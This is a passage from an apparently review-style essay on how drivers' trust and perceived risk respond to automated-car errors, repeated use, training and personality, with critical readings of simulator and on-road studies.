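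The results fit better with the idea that the same events change both judgements. Avetisyan and colleagues also asked about emotions, and estimated how much of the errors' effect on trust each emotion accounted for. Anxiety accounted for about 18%. It would probably have accounted for more if fear were the main reason that errors reduce trust, although people watching a video have little reason to be afraid. Confidence accounted for 47%, but this score included feeling "secure" and "confident", which is hard to tell apart from trusting the car.

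### Changing the danger

In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) made the drive itself more dangerous. Forty people with little or no experience of automated driving used a Level 3 system in a simulator. They covered the same 33 km of motorway three times and could watch YouTube on a tablet while the car drove. The experimenters asked them eight times per drive to rate their current trust in the system from 1 to 7.

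The first drive was sunny and the automation worked reliably. The second had heavy rain and poor visibility, and the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times. Participants also believed that half of their payment depended on how well they drove, though everyone got the full amount.

Average trust was 5.72 in the low-risk drive and 3.77 in the high-risk drive. Drivers also took control more often in the high-risk drive (3.3 times, compared with 1.3) and spent less time looking at the video (27%, compared with 42%). They almost certainly noticed the difference between the drives and acted on it.

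It is much harder to say why drivers' trust fell, because the high-risk drive combined bad weather and a financial threat with worse driving by the car. The car's swerves gave drivers a good reason to trust the automation less even if they weren't frightened. Ebinger and colleagues didn't ask how risky the drives felt, so we can't tell from their data whether the drivers who felt most at risk lost the most trust.

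Another weakness is that the low-risk drive always came first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that trust usually grows with use, so this order should have reduced the difference in trust between the drives. That is reasonable, but a faultless first drive may also have made the swerves in the second more disappointing.

A better test would change the surroundings and keep the automation the same. Correa-Jullian and colleagues did this by varying traffic. In each of four drives, the car cut its following distance to 3.5 seconds at some point, in light or heavy traffic and with or without a visual warning to brake. After each drive, participants rated whether they understood the system, agreed with its decisions and found it trustworthy. With a warning, average trust was 4.96 out of 7 in light traffic and 4.35 in heavy traffic. Without one, it was 3.89 in both. Heavier traffic therefore lowered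 trust only when the car gave a warning, and by less than the missing warning did in light traffic.

Evidence from real roads also suggests that outside danger has a limited effect on trust in the automation. In *On road trust and perceived risk in level 2 automation*, drivers rated their trust in the situation separately from their trust in the automation. Neither driving conditions nor conflicts between driver and automation affected their trust in the automation. Their trust in the situation was 8.2% higher, presumably because they also had confidence in themselves. The drivers were using Level 2 automation, though, and ordinary traffic may not have been dangerous enough to change their trust in it.

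Results from outside driving are similar. *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, a dissertation on people working with an autonomous teammate, reports that trust fell after automation failures in training. Its results were mixed on whether greater risk lowered trust. People seem to judge automation mainly by how it performs, and a dangerous setting only sometimes adds to their distrust.

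### False alarms and misses

If trust depends on how well the car performs, the kind of mistake it makes should matter. In *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures*, Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues (2022) compared two kinds. They analysed data from 59 students who played Tetris on a tablet while a simulated Level 3 car drove. Each student went through eight events, such as a deer on the road ahead or a bus stopping suddenly. Every 25 seconds, the students rated on a screen how much they trusted the car, from 0 to 10.

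For 16 drivers, all eight takeover requests were justified. For another 22, four of the requests were false alarms, with no hazard on the road. For the remaining 21, the car missed four of the hazards. Average trust was 7.97 with no mistakes, 7.70 with false alarms and 5.60 with misses. The difference between false alarms and no mistakes wasn't significant. Judging by the published statistics, the comparison of the three groups seems to have used 50 drivers rather than 59, but trust fell so much with misses that this probably doesn't matter.

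A false alarm puts nobody in danger, whereas a miss leaves the driver heading for a hazard without a warning, so the result could mean that drivers lose trust when a mistake makes them feel at risk. But drivers could also take a false alarm as caution and a miss as a sign that the car can't detect what is in front of it. Ayoub and colleagues had told drivers beforehand that such mistakes could happen, which may have made the false alarms easier to forgive.

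Asking drivers about perceived risk after each event would have helped explain the drop in trust. So would testing a harmless failure, such as the car not announcing an empty can on the road. If drivers lost as much trust over the can as over a deer, the failure itself would explain the drop, but if they lost trust only over the deer, danger would be part of the explanation.

Ayoub and colleagues also trained a program to predict from heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements whether a driver's trust was at least 5 out of 10. It was right 81.6% of the time, only slightly better than the 78% it would have scored by always predicting 5 or higher. When the researchers used equal numbers of high and low ratings, accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. The signals contain some information about trust, but a car that relied on them would often be wrong about the driver's trust.

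In the 2021 experiment by Ayoub and colleagues, trust followed the car's performance more closely. In each of three sessions, 42 people watched 20 videos of situations in which a driver might want to take over. The car failed in one, four or six of the 20, giving an accuracy of 95%, 80% or 70%. Nobody told participants these figures, but their average trust was highest at 95% and lowest at 70%. The answers to all six statements on the trust scale changed with accuracy, including the one about whether the situation was risky. The same events again seem to have changed both trust and perceived risk, which is unsurprising because at least some of the failure videos ended in a crash.

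### How long a failure affects trust

In the third drive of Ebinger and colleagues' experiment, the weather was no longer a factor, but the car swerved right into the next lane twice, for about 20 seconds each time. This happened early in the drive for half of the participants and late for the other half. Trust fell by 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, but the difference was not significant.

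In the early-failure group, trust was already rising again ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it kept rising for some time. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) also found that trust fell after takeovers and malfunctions, then recovered while the car drove without errors.

The gradual recovery suggests that trust did not depend only on how dangerous the present moment felt. If it had, trust should have returned to normal once the car was back in its lane, but it took longer. The delay is consistent with drivers having learned something about the car and needing to see it drive well before they trusted it again. However, they may also have kept feeling at risk for a while, and Ebinger and colleagues have no risk ratings that could rule this out.

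### Overtrust

Overtrust means trusting a system beyond what it can do. What counts as overtrust depends on the level of automation. A driver who watches a film in a Level 2 car is misusing the car. A driver who does this in a Level 3 car is overtrusting it only if they expect the car to handle something it can't, or assume it will always warn them in time. Walker and colleagues add that non-driving tasks can make trust harder to correct, because a driver looking at a screen doesn't see how well the car is driving.

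The usual worry is that drivers who trust the car watch the road less, and so need longer to understand the situation when it asks them to take over. The evidence that trusting drivers watch the road less is mixed. Participants in Ebinger and colleagues' study did so in the drive where they trusted the car more, but some of the earlier studies cited in that paper found no correlation between trust and monitoring.

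Drivers' stated trust may also be a poor guide to what they will do. In the 2021 video experiment, participants decided halfway through each video whether they would take over, and could change that decision after seeing what the car did. Before the 20 test videos, half of the participants had watched ten in which the car succeeded, and half had watched ten in which it failed. Those who had started with failures changed their decisions more often, whereas the car's accuracy in the test videos had no significant effect. Participants' trust ratings had adjusted to the car's current performance, but their decisions still reflected their first impression. An early run of good drives could have a similar effect on a real owner, although choosing an answer during a paused video is very different from taking the wheel.

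### Whether trusting drivers take over worse

*Exploring How Physio-Psychological States Affect Drivers' Takeover Performance in Conditional Automated Vehicles*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, reports a result that seems to contradict the worry about overtrust. In a simulator, 42 drivers each took over 21 times, with ten seconds' notice, to leave the motorway at an exit, avoid an accident scene or slow down for fog. Before most of the requests, they did a spoken task, such as counting backwards from 3,000 in threes. After each takeover, they filled in questionnaires about their trust and workload.

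The researchers analysed 812 of these takeovers with a structural equation model, which estimates multiple relationships between variables at once. They chose the direction of each relationship themselves, so a good fit to the data doesn't prove that trust causes better or worse takeovers. The model gives the strength of each relationship in standard deviations, a measure of how widely values are spread around their average.

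Drivers who trusted the automation more took over more smoothly but more slowly. Each additional standard deviation of trust was associated with 0.083 standard deviations better takeover quality and 0.137 standard deviations longer takeover time. Both relationships are very weak. The link with takeover time appears in the model and the conclusions, but one sentence in the discussion contradicts it.

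Wang and colleagues cite two earlier studies that make trust look more dangerous than their own results do. Payre and colleagues (2016) found that drivers with more trust took longer to take over, which Wang and colleagues also found. Körber and colleagues (2018) found that more trust went with a shorter minimum time to collision. The disagreement is therefore only about how well drivers handled the takeover once it had begun.

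Much of that disagreement could come from how the researchers measured takeover quality. Wang and colleagues' score was higher when drivers braked gently, slowed gradually and strayed less from the centre of the lane. A takeover can be smooth by this standard and still have a short minimum time to collision.

Suppose a car is doing 110 km/h and is ten seconds from a crashed vehicle. One driver waits three seconds and then changes lane smoothly over the next five, leaving the blocked lane with two seconds to spare. Another also waits three seconds, but brakes at 6 m/s² for two seconds before making the same five-second lane change, and leaves the lane with nearly four seconds to spare. The second driver would have a larger safety margin than the first but score worse for gentle braking.

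The time available probably matters too. Ten seconds is generous, and takeover time had no significant relationship with takeover quality in Wang and colleagues' data. A driver who starts half a second late can still change lanes smoothly if there is plenty of time left, but the same delay takes up much more of the margin when a hazard is only four or five seconds away.

The spoken tasks may also have hidden the harm that trust can do, because drivers who are counting aloud can trust the car and still watch the road. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for visual or manual tasks. The car also issued a request in every event, and no driver took over before one. High trust was therefore mostly justified in this experiment, and the results provide little evidence about drivers who trust a car that then fails without warning.

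The timing of the trust ratings is another possible explanation. Drivers rated their trust after each takeover, and although the experimenters reminded them to think only of the time before it, a smooth takeover could still have raised their ratings. Körber and colleagues manipulated trust with introductory information before the drive, so a good takeover couldn't have produced the difference in trust between their groups. Their result is therefore stronger evidence about the effects of trust.

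Higher trust therefore probably makes drivers somewhat slower to take over, and it may leave them with a smaller margin in urgent events. It is less clear whether feeling safe contributes to the delay. Wang and colleagues found that higher trust went with lower skin conductance and suggest that trusting drivers were less stressed, but they didn't ask about perceived risk. A trusting driver could be slow because they feel safe, or because they have been paying less attention to the road. To find out which, experimenters would have to ask drivers about both trust and perceived risk before an urgent request, and record where they were looking when it came.

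## Experience with automation and with takeovers

People who use a Level 3 car repeatedly feel safer in it and look at the road less. It is much less clear whether they also come to see takeovers as less risky. Repetition seems to make takeovers less demanding, but in a six-session simulator study, when drivers waited for the request, they rated the takeover about as critical in the last session as in the first.

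### What counts as experience

Researchers use "experience" to mean regular use of driver assistance, previous exposure to takeover requests, or training. These could affect perceived risk differently.

Someone who regularly uses adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and distance, has seen the car brake for traffic many times and knows roughly when it brakes late. This experience could lower perceived risk in ordinary traffic but raise it near roadworks, where the driver remembers the car failing to detect the lane markings. Using the system gives little practice at takeovers, though, because a Level 2 driver is supposed to be watching the road already.

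A driver who has been through several takeover requests knows what the sound means and where to look first. According to Fuller's account, feeling more capable should lower perceived risk. Habituation, the weakening of a response to something repeated, should lower it too. Practice gives a driver good reason to feel less at risk, but a driver who has only got used to the alarm may be as likely to crash as before. Researchers can't tell from a falling risk rating which of these has happened unless they also measure the danger. A single frightening takeover could also raise the rating.

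The effect of training presumably depends on what it covers. Lessons about crashes and the system's limits should raise perceived risk, at least at first, while successful practice should lower it.

### Thirty drivers in a Toyota

*On road trust and perceived risk in level 2 automation*, which Toyota funded, provides on-road evidence about regular users. Thirty people drove a Toyota Corolla for about an hour on public roads near Delft and Rotterdam, partly by hand and partly with driving support. Eighteen had used adaptive cruise control before, and 14 of those had also used steering support. The car's Level 2 automation could not keep it in its lane without the driver's help, and nobody faced a Level 3 takeover request.

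Participants answered questions about risk and trust before and after the drive. The table gives their average agreement, from 0% (strongly disagree) to 100% (strongly agree).

| Group | Perceived risk before | Perceived risk after | Trust before | Trust after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced (18) | 38.5% | 35.4% | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Inexperienced (12) | 37.8% | 32.5% | 66.3% | 71.8% |

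The two groups reported almost the same risk, and neither group's rating changed significantly during the drive. But the groups were small, and judging by the published spread of the ratings, experienced drivers' true average after the drive could be anywhere from about 7 points lower to 12 points higher than that of inexperienced drivers. Traffic also differed slightly between the groups, with inexperienced drivers meeting about six more merging vehicles per hour.

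The result for trust is less certain. The paper reports identical test statistics for the effects of experience on trust and on perceived risk. This is probably a copying error, and the numbers fit the risk ratings better. The paper also describes the correlation between trust and perceived risk as strongly positive in one place and strongly negative in another, though a negative correlation is far more plausible.

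The drive may have been too short or too uneventful to change anyone's mind. The study also provides little evidence about how experience affects the perceived risk of a takeover, since the questionnaires covered driving with the system in general.

### What behaviour and bodily signals revealed

The same drivers could report risk at any moment by squeezing a pressure sensor on their thumb. Half of them sometimes forgot to press it, half sometimes pressed it late, and only eight had no difficulty. The researchers had used a similar device successfully in a simulator, and they suspect that real driving left people too little attention to use this one.

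Drivers rarely reported risk even when the vehicle data suggested danger. They reported it in 3.2% of cases where they were less than 0.8 seconds behind another vehicle, and in 5.3% of cases where the time to collision was under three seconds. The second figure is too low to support the paper's claim that drivers often perceived a short time to collision as risky, even allowing for cases they forgot to report.

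Driving support reduced the number of very short gaps, from about 81 an hour to 11 on quiet motorways, but drivers did not report less risk while using it. They had hardly noticed the danger it reduced, so regular users could become safer in this respect without feeling safer.

Foot position was no better as a sign of how safe people felt. With cruise control on, drivers kept a foot on or above the pedals 65.8% of the time, and experience made no difference. Drivers moved their feet further from the pedals later in the drive, but their trust in the automation did not rise, so they may just have wanted a more comfortable position.

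Skin conductance was the most useful bodily signal. It rose on average when drivers reported risk. During hard braking, it peaked more than a second before the strongest deceleration, which suggests it reflected alarm more than the effort of braking. But at least a quarter of events produced no response, and fewer than half stood out from normal variation. Heart rate and pupil size did not change with reported risk.

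The researchers also trained a neural network on ten-second samples of all three signals. It recognised 58.6% of the risky events and 63.7% of the uneventful periods, compared with about half of each by guessing. Forgotten and late presses made the training data unreliable, so better reports might improve the network's accuracy somewhat. For now, a car could not use these signals to tell whether an experienced driver is calmer than a new one at a particular moment.

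### The first takeover request

A driver's first takeover request may differ from later ones. A simulator experiment compared four groups of drivers who had received a description of takeover requests, a practice request, both, or neither. All the drivers then had two takeovers. The preparation improved performance more in the first takeover than in the second, presumably because the unprepared drivers had also had some practice by the second.

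Drivers with no preparation trusted the automation most, both before and after using it. They may not have realised that they would sometimes need to take over. If so, they could have felt safer than other drivers until the first request and then been more alarmed by it. The experiment can't show whether this happened, because it examined takeover performance and trust.

Most takeover experiments, including Liang and colleagues', let participants practise first, but a new owner may get the first request at 120 km/h without any practice. Published ratings could therefore understate how risky a first real takeover feels.

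### Repeating takeovers within a session

Takeovers become less demanding with repetition, even within a single session. In another simulator experiment, 20 drivers with an average age of 26 went through the same six situations three times, making 18 takeovers each. The car was always in the middle lane of a motorway at 120 km/h, and the driver was answering a quiz when the request came. Depending on the traffic, the right response was to move left, move right or follow the car ahead. Drivers announced their choice as soon as they had made it, and rated how demanding the takeover was on a 20-point workload questionnaire.

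Each repetition of a situation lowered the workload rating by 0.83 points on average. This was about the same as having one and a half fewer vehicles to consider, since each additional vehicle raised the rating by 0.55 points. Drivers also decided about 1.1 seconds sooner with each repetition. However, repetition explained only 5% of the variation in either measure.

The experimenters attribute these changes to familiarity with the situations. But by the third round everyone had also had more general practice at takeovers, and the design can't separate the two. Adding a few new situations to the last round would have helped, because if drivers had found those as easy as the repeated ones, general practice would be the better explanation. The distinction matters for real driving, where the same arrangement of vehicles never occurs twice.

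Lower workload doesn't necessarily mean lower perceived risk, although the questionnaire partly measures insecurity and stress. The takeover requests were also deliberately non-critical. The almost unchanged comfort ratings in Van Elburg and colleagues' repeated pedestrian scenario suggest that getting used to an event doesn't always make it feel safer.

### Six sessions with a Level 3 car

Few researchers have followed drivers over several days. In *Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur*, Metz, Wörle and colleagues (2020) invited 31 people with an average age of 37 to a moving simulator on six days. The simulated car drove itself at up to 130 km/h and changed lanes on its own. Participants could switch the system on and off as they liked and bring anything they wanted, such as something to read or eat.

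Each takeover request came 15 seconds before the system reached its limit, for reasons such as roadworks, missing lane markings or a motorway exit. After every takeover, drivers rated how critical it had been on a scale based on one by Neukum and colleagues. The analysis of change covers four drives of about half an hour, each with two to five requests. It leaves out two 90-minute drives that the researchers deliberately made monotonous to study tiredness.

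Participants felt safer and less stressed with repeated use. Their trust rose until the fourth session, then dipped slightly. The share of automated driving time they spent on other activities grew from 68% in the first session to about 80%, and tasks that occupied their hands rose from 32% to 63%. They looked at the road 30% of the time in the first session and 20% by the fourth.

Their ratings of takeovers followed a different pattern. When drivers took control after the request, their ratings of criticality did not change over the sessions, and neither did their agreement that they had felt safe during takeovers. Criticality ratings fell over the sessions when drivers took control before the request, which they often did at exits and intersections because the navigation system announced these in advance. However, drivers chose when to do this, so they may have picked easier moments.

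Little room for improvement could be one reason for the lack of change after a request. With 15 seconds available, drivers rated most takeovers harmless or unpleasant, and only 7 of 433 dangerous. Metz and colleagues also suggest that there were too few requests for drivers to adapt to them. Two effects may also have cancelled out. Practice may have made takeovers feel safer, while drivers who had looked at the road less knew less about the traffic when the request came.

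Drivers did not become better at taking over, either. They looked up in less than a second in every session and were driving manually after three to four seconds, slightly later in the second session. Experts who scored the videos found errors in 56% to 69% of takeovers, depending on the session. Most were small, such as jerky steering or a forgotten indicator, and the experts judged only one takeover critical. So if these drivers had begun to see takeovers as less risky, they would have had no improvement in performance to justify it.

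Metz and colleagues connect their results with risk homeostasis, the theory that people adjust their behaviour to keep perceived risk at a level they accept. The theory reasonably explains the growing use of phones and books, since drivers who feel safer would look away from the road more. However, it also implies that perceived risk should return to its original level, but participants said they felt safer.

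Trust also grows outside the simulator. *L3/L4 long-term study about user experiences* summarises repeated-use research from L3Pilot, the European project to which Metz and colleagues' study belonged. This research included a simulator study, one with a hidden human driver and another on real roads. Overall, drivers came to trust the automation over several drives.

Experience of the system's limits may matter more than hours of use. In two simulator studies of Level 2 automation in a city, 45 people made five drives each. For some, the car worked without fault until it failed at the end. For the others, it also reached its limits earlier and asked them to take over, which limited their trust, helped them keep watching the road and improved their responses. An owner whose car almost never issues a request might therefore feel very safe but be poorly prepared when it does.

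### Training new drivers

The most detailed recent training experiment improved how novices took over, but did not measure whether they saw less risk. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, recruited 24 men and 24 women in China with an average age of 22. All had held a licence for no more than a year, had driven less than 5,000 km in the past year and had never used driver assistance. The researchers divided them at random into three groups of 16:

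- **Control.** These drivers learned only how to operate the system.
- **Knowledge and attitude.** These drivers also discussed real crashes, learned about the system's limits and the effects of distraction, and studied their legal responsibilities.
- **Knowledge, attitude and practice.** These drivers received the same lessons and then learned a takeover routine. They were to scan the road and mirrors, switch off the automation with the pedals, wheel or a button, and then choose a manoeuvre. They practised it four times and got feedback on their speed and accuracy after each attempt.

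In the test, each driver took over four times because of roadworks or dense fog, with 6 or 10 seconds' notice. Before each request, they were doing arithmetic at their own pace or a number-memory task at the computer's pace.

Both trained groups, one with lessons only and one with lessons and practice, switched off the automation about 0.8 seconds sooner than the control group. Only the group with practice kept significantly closer to the middle of the lane than the control group, by about 11 centimetres. Drivers with practice also rated their workload 2.4 points lower than the control group on a 20-point scale, and 1.6 points lower than the lessons-only group. This suggests that lessons can make drivers respond sooner, but that drivers need practice to find the takeover easier.

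Some of the faster response may have come from drivers paying less attention to the other tasks. Before the request, the share of time drivers spent looking at the task screen was 15 percentage points lower than in the control group for those given lessons, and 23 points lower for those given lessons and practice. The practice group also completed fewer arithmetic tasks. Drivers who are already watching the road will respond sooner, but a Level 3 car is supposed to let them do something else. The lessons had warned them about neglecting "supervisory duties", which are part of using Level 2.

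Wang and colleagues also report that heart rate rose less with practice, which they interpret as a sign of confidence. But the difference was less than one beat per minute, and heart rate is a poor measure of perceived risk. The paper gives a p-value of 0.04 for the overall effect of training on heart rate, but the published statistic corresponds to about 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

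The experiment's closest measure of perceived risk was a trust questionnaire after each takeover, which included the statement "I would feel safe in the vehicle with driving automation." Overall trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The crash stories evidently did not make people much more distrustful, but 16 drivers per group is too few to rule out a modest effect. Knowing what to do could also make drivers worry less about taking over, even if their opinion of the car stayed the same.

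The practice group had another advantage in this test because it had already made four more takeovers than the other groups. To find out whether the routine itself helped, another group would have to make four takeovers without instruction or feedback. The researchers also tested everyone immediately after training, so it is unclear whether the benefits would last until a real request weeks or months later. Drivers could easily have rated the risk of each takeover along with their workload.

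### Who chooses to use automation

Comparing users with non-users can be misleading because people choose whether to use automation. Those who already feel safe with it are more likely to buy it, switch it on and keep using it. If regular users report less risk, experience may have reassured them, or frightened users may have stopped using the automation.

*Why Do I Have to Take Over Control? (2021)* cites a study in which Tesla drivers using Level 2 automation did not see common failures, such as wrongly detected lanes and hard braking, as risky. They might have got used to the failures. But they were also experienced drivers who considered themselves good with computers and cared about how the automation worked, so they may never have been easily alarmed by it.

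*A Multi-Dimensional Psychological Model of Driver Takeover Safety in Automated Vehicles* (2025) is based on interviews with 385 users of features such as adaptive cruise control and automatic parking in Shaoguan, China. Frequent users' intention to take over depended more on their attitude and how much control they felt they had, while less experienced drivers' intention depended more on what other people expected of them. The survey did not measure perceived risk, and participants were interviewed only once, so it can't show whether frequent use had changed their beliefs.

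Finding no difference between users and non-users can also be misleading. Suppose future buyers of an automated car rate the risk of a takeover at 3 out of 10 before buying it, and everyone else rates it at 5. The buyers then have a few bad takeovers, and their rating rises to 5. A survey conducted then would find no difference between owners and non-owners, and researchers might conclude that experience has no effect, although it raised the owners' ratings by two points. The similar ratings in the Toyota study could have arisen in a similar way, though the drivers' previous experience was only with Level 2.

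Statistical models that include frequency of use have the same weakness. How often drivers used assistance had little importance in Liang and colleagues' model of worry, but starting to use it could still change a driver's worry.

### Following new owners

A before-and-after study would compare each owner with themselves. Researchers could recruit people who have ordered a Level 3 car and ask them to rate a set of simulated takeovers before delivery, then again one month and six months after it. In the example above, they would see the rating rise from 3 to 5.

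Researchers would also need a comparison group, because repeating the test could make the takeovers feel less risky. People still waiting for their cars would be suitable, since they have made the same choice but have not yet used the automation. If owners' ratings fell by two points and the waiting group's fell by one, only the one-point difference could be attributed to owning the car.

The cars' records would show how many takeover requests each owner had received, how urgent they were and how close any came to ending in a crash. With these, researchers could check whether perceived risk falls because owners get better at taking over or only because nothing has gone wrong yet. They would also have to keep questioning owners who stop using the system, since those may be the people it alarmed most. Otherwise, average perceived risk could fall even if no owner had changed their mind.

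Such a study would be hard to run now. Mercedes-Benz and BMW have withdrawn their Level 3 systems, and a cautious system may issue few urgent requests in six months. Metz and colleagues' experiment comes closest, since it followed the same people, all using the same system. But it had no comparison group, and its participants knew that missing a request could not hurt them.

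## Personality, risk attitude and driving style

Two people with the same experience of the same car may disagree about how dangerous a takeover was, perhaps because one is more anxious or more reckless by nature. There is some evidence that nervous people trust automated cars less and use automation less. But very little of it concerns the perceived risk of a takeover, and most of the effects are small.

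### What the questionnaires ask

Psychologists often describe personality with five broad traits, the Big Five. People rate how well short descriptions fit them. The description "has an active imagination" counts towards openness, "does a thorough job" towards conscientiousness, "outgoing, sociable" towards extraversion, "generally trusting" towards agreeableness, and "gets nervous easily" towards neuroticism.

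Risk-taking attitude is narrower. Liang and colleagues measured it with ten statements, such as "I enjoy the feeling of pushing a car to its maximum capability limits." Five describe ordinary caution, such as keeping enough distance, and agreeing with them lowers the score. Someone with a high score may still perceive a lot of risk, and may enjoy driving fast because it feels dangerous.

In driving-style inventories, people report how they typically drive. Liang and colleagues drew on these inventories to score four takeover styles: anxious, reckless, angry and patient. Because drivers answered after their takeovers, statements such as "I felt nervous when I was taking over car control" partly describe what had just happened.

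### How a trait could change a risk rating

A nervous driver might be more alarmed than a calm one by the same stationary truck. Nervousness could also raise perceived risk by lowering trust, if nervous people doubt that the car will warn them in time, or by lowering confidence, if they doubt that they can steer around the truck. It could even make the takeover itself easier, because a driver who distrusts the car may keep watching the road instead of reading.

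Indirect effects tend to be small because the steps multiply. Suppose that people who are one standard deviation more neurotic have 0.20 standard deviations less trust, and that each standard deviation of trust lowers perceived risk by 0.30. The effect of neuroticism through trust is then:

0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 standard deviations more perceived risk

If worry ratings have a standard deviation of one point, that is 0.06 points on a five-point scale. The 0.30 is invented and may be too large, since Avetisyan and colleagues' robotaxi experiment found little evidence that trust lowers perceived risk.

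In *Take-Over Intention during Conditionally Automated Driving in China*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2021) surveyed 277 drivers who were waiting at car maintenance shops in Hefei. None had used a Level 3 car, so they first watched a 28-second video about automated driving. They then rated how willing they would be to take control in 29 situations, such as heavy rain or roadworks. The researchers kept 22 of these for the analysis. The survey also measured drivers' confidence in their own driving and how likely they thought a crash was, but it did not measure personality traits.

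Confidence and expected crashes were both related to takeover intention through trust, but only weakly. One standard deviation more confidence went with 0.12 standard deviations more trust, and one standard deviation more trust went with 0.22 less intention to take over in bad weather. Through trust, then, one standard deviation more confidence went with only about 0.03 less intention to take over. The indirect link from expected crashes was about as weak, but more expected crashes went with more intention to take over. Feng and colleagues had expected confident drivers to trust the automation less, but these drivers trusted it slightly more. In this model, perceived risk was a possible cause, not the outcome.

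An explanation based on confidence looks more promising for takeovers, because drivers' ratings of their spare capacity best predicted worry in Liang and colleagues' experiment. This also makes the low importance of style and risk attitude in the same model (all below 0.05) harder to interpret. If an anxious style makes drivers feel less capable, the style itself will have little importance in a model that already includes their capability ratings.

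### The Big Five, trust and use

The largest study, *Examining the effect of personality on user acceptance of conditionally automated vehicles* (Nordhoff and Lehtonen, 2025), analysed answers about trust and acceptance from 9,339 drivers in nine countries, collected in February 2021. The questionnaire had two descriptions for each personality trait, but one of each pair fitted the statistical model poorly, so the analysis used only one answer per trait.

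In *Personality Openness Predicts Driver Trust in Automated Driving*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2020) measured trust and behaviour in a simulator. Twenty-eight students answered eight questions on each personality trait, then spent about 40 minutes in a simulated Level 2 car while doing sums on a tablet. They faced 24 emergencies, such as pedestrians crossing, and knew the car would fail to handle two of them.

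The third study, *The Effects of Type of Road and Driver Personality on Drivers’ Automation* (Halama, Thüring and Brandenburg, 2023), observed 38 people driving a Tesla with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, on 24 km of real roads in the north of Berlin. The experimenters noted whether drivers handed control to the car during six stretches of about two minutes each.

The table shows how each trait was related to trust or use. The survey figures come from a model that includes all five traits, and the others are simple correlations. A correlation is statistically significant if it is beyond about ±0.37 with 28 people or ±0.32 with 38.

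| Trait | Trust, survey (9,339 people) | Trust, simulator (28) | Use of automation, real roads (38) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | 0.08 | −0.53 | −0.05 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.17 | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Extraversion | 0.06 | −0.39 | −0.06 |
| Agreeableness | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| Neuroticism | −0.20 | 0.15 | −0.40 |

Of the five personality traits in the survey, neuroticism was the most strongly related to trust, but all five together explained only 7% of the variation in trust. Personality's direct effects on whether people intended to use a Level 3 car were even weaker, at below 0.10, and its other effects in the nine-country analysis were all below 0.25.

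The results behind these averages varied widely between countries. The effect of neuroticism on trust ranged from −0.08 in Hungary to −0.57 in China. Nordhoff and Lehtonen write that it was strongest in Brazil and suggest catering for nervous Brazilians, but their figure for Brazil is −0.24, which is weaker than China's.

The wording of the questions may have produced part of this effect. Both statements about trust were negative (being suspicious of the car and hesitating to use it), so people who tend to agree with any statement would appear distrustful as well as nervous. More neurotic respondents also seemed less willing to monitor the car or to stop what they were doing when asked to take over, which would be odd for people who distrust it. Those statements were also negative ("I would not want to..."), so a habit of agreeing would explain both results.

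This problem doesn't affect the Tesla study, where neurotic drivers actually used the automation less. Affinity for technology, or how much someone enjoys using it, correlated slightly more strongly with use (r = 0.46). But drivers used at least the speed control in 207 of the 228 stretches, so both correlations may depend on a few people who left it off. Halama and colleagues also suspect that the chance to drive a Tesla attracted people already keen on automation.

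Drivers also handed over both steering and speed more often on motorways (76% of stretches) than on rural roads (63%). After each stretch, they rated how critical the car's offer to take control had seemed, which is the closest measure of perceived risk in the three studies. Higher ratings went with less use of the automation (r = −0.21), but ratings did not differ significantly between road types. Halama and colleagues had the data to test whether neurotic drivers gave higher criticality ratings, but did not do so.

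The results for openness conflict. In the simulator, more open students trusted the car less, looked at the road more often (r = 0.49) and took over in more of the emergencies (r = 0.45). With only 28 people, the true correlation with trust could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.75 to −0.20. A few of the 25 correlations between traits and measures of trust could also have been significant by chance, but openness was significantly related to all five measures, which is harder to explain that way.

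Li and colleagues suggest that open people like intellectual challenges and that automated driving offered them too few. Boredom might lead someone to take over more often, but it's less obvious why it would make them distrust the car. The two studies also asked about different things, so an open person may like the idea of an automated car, as the survey suggests, and still be quick to doubt a particular car they have been told can crash.

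Conscientiousness was the only trait whose relationship had the same direction in all three studies, although it was significant only in the survey. Perhaps people who do a thorough job are more reluctant to leave driving to a machine. Nordhoff and Lehtonen had predicted the opposite because they expected such people to find the automation useful. Seeing oneself as "generally trusting" was not related to trusting the car.

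### Believers, oscillators and disbelievers

Researchers can sort drivers into types instead of correlating one trait at a time. Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues (2023) did this in *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving*, with 70 students in a simulated Level 3 car. They used the same set-up as Ayoub and colleagues' experiment, in which some drivers experienced four false alarms and others four missed hazards.

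The researchers then used K-means clustering, which places people in a chosen number of groups so that members of each group have similar scores. It used 48 pieces of information about each student, including personality, trust before and during the drive, emotions, and which kind of mistakes the car had made. With the number of groups set at three, the result was:

| Group | Students | Trust before the drive (0 to 1) | Trust during the drive (0 to 1) |
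| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Believers | 31 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Oscillators | 23 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Disbelievers | 16 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

Believers' trust tended to grow during the drive. Oscillators started with the most trust, but it then rose and fell depending on what the car had just done. Disbelievers' trust stayed low or dropped.

The best single predictor of a student's group was which mistakes the car had made, followed by how "freaked out" and how confused the student said automated vehicles made them feel. The car's mistakes alone were enough to place 60% of students in the right group. The groups are therefore not simply personality types. A student might be a disbeliever partly because the car had failed to warn them four times, and might have been a believer in a better car.

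The three groups differed little in personality. General nervousness was practically identical (0.57, 0.57 and 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1), although believers were much less nervous about automated vehicles. Of the Big Five traits, only agreeableness is reported to differ, but the published test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09, not the printed 0.033. The clearest difference was on one agreeableness question, about finding fault with others, on which disbelievers scored 0.62 and the other groups just under 0.40.

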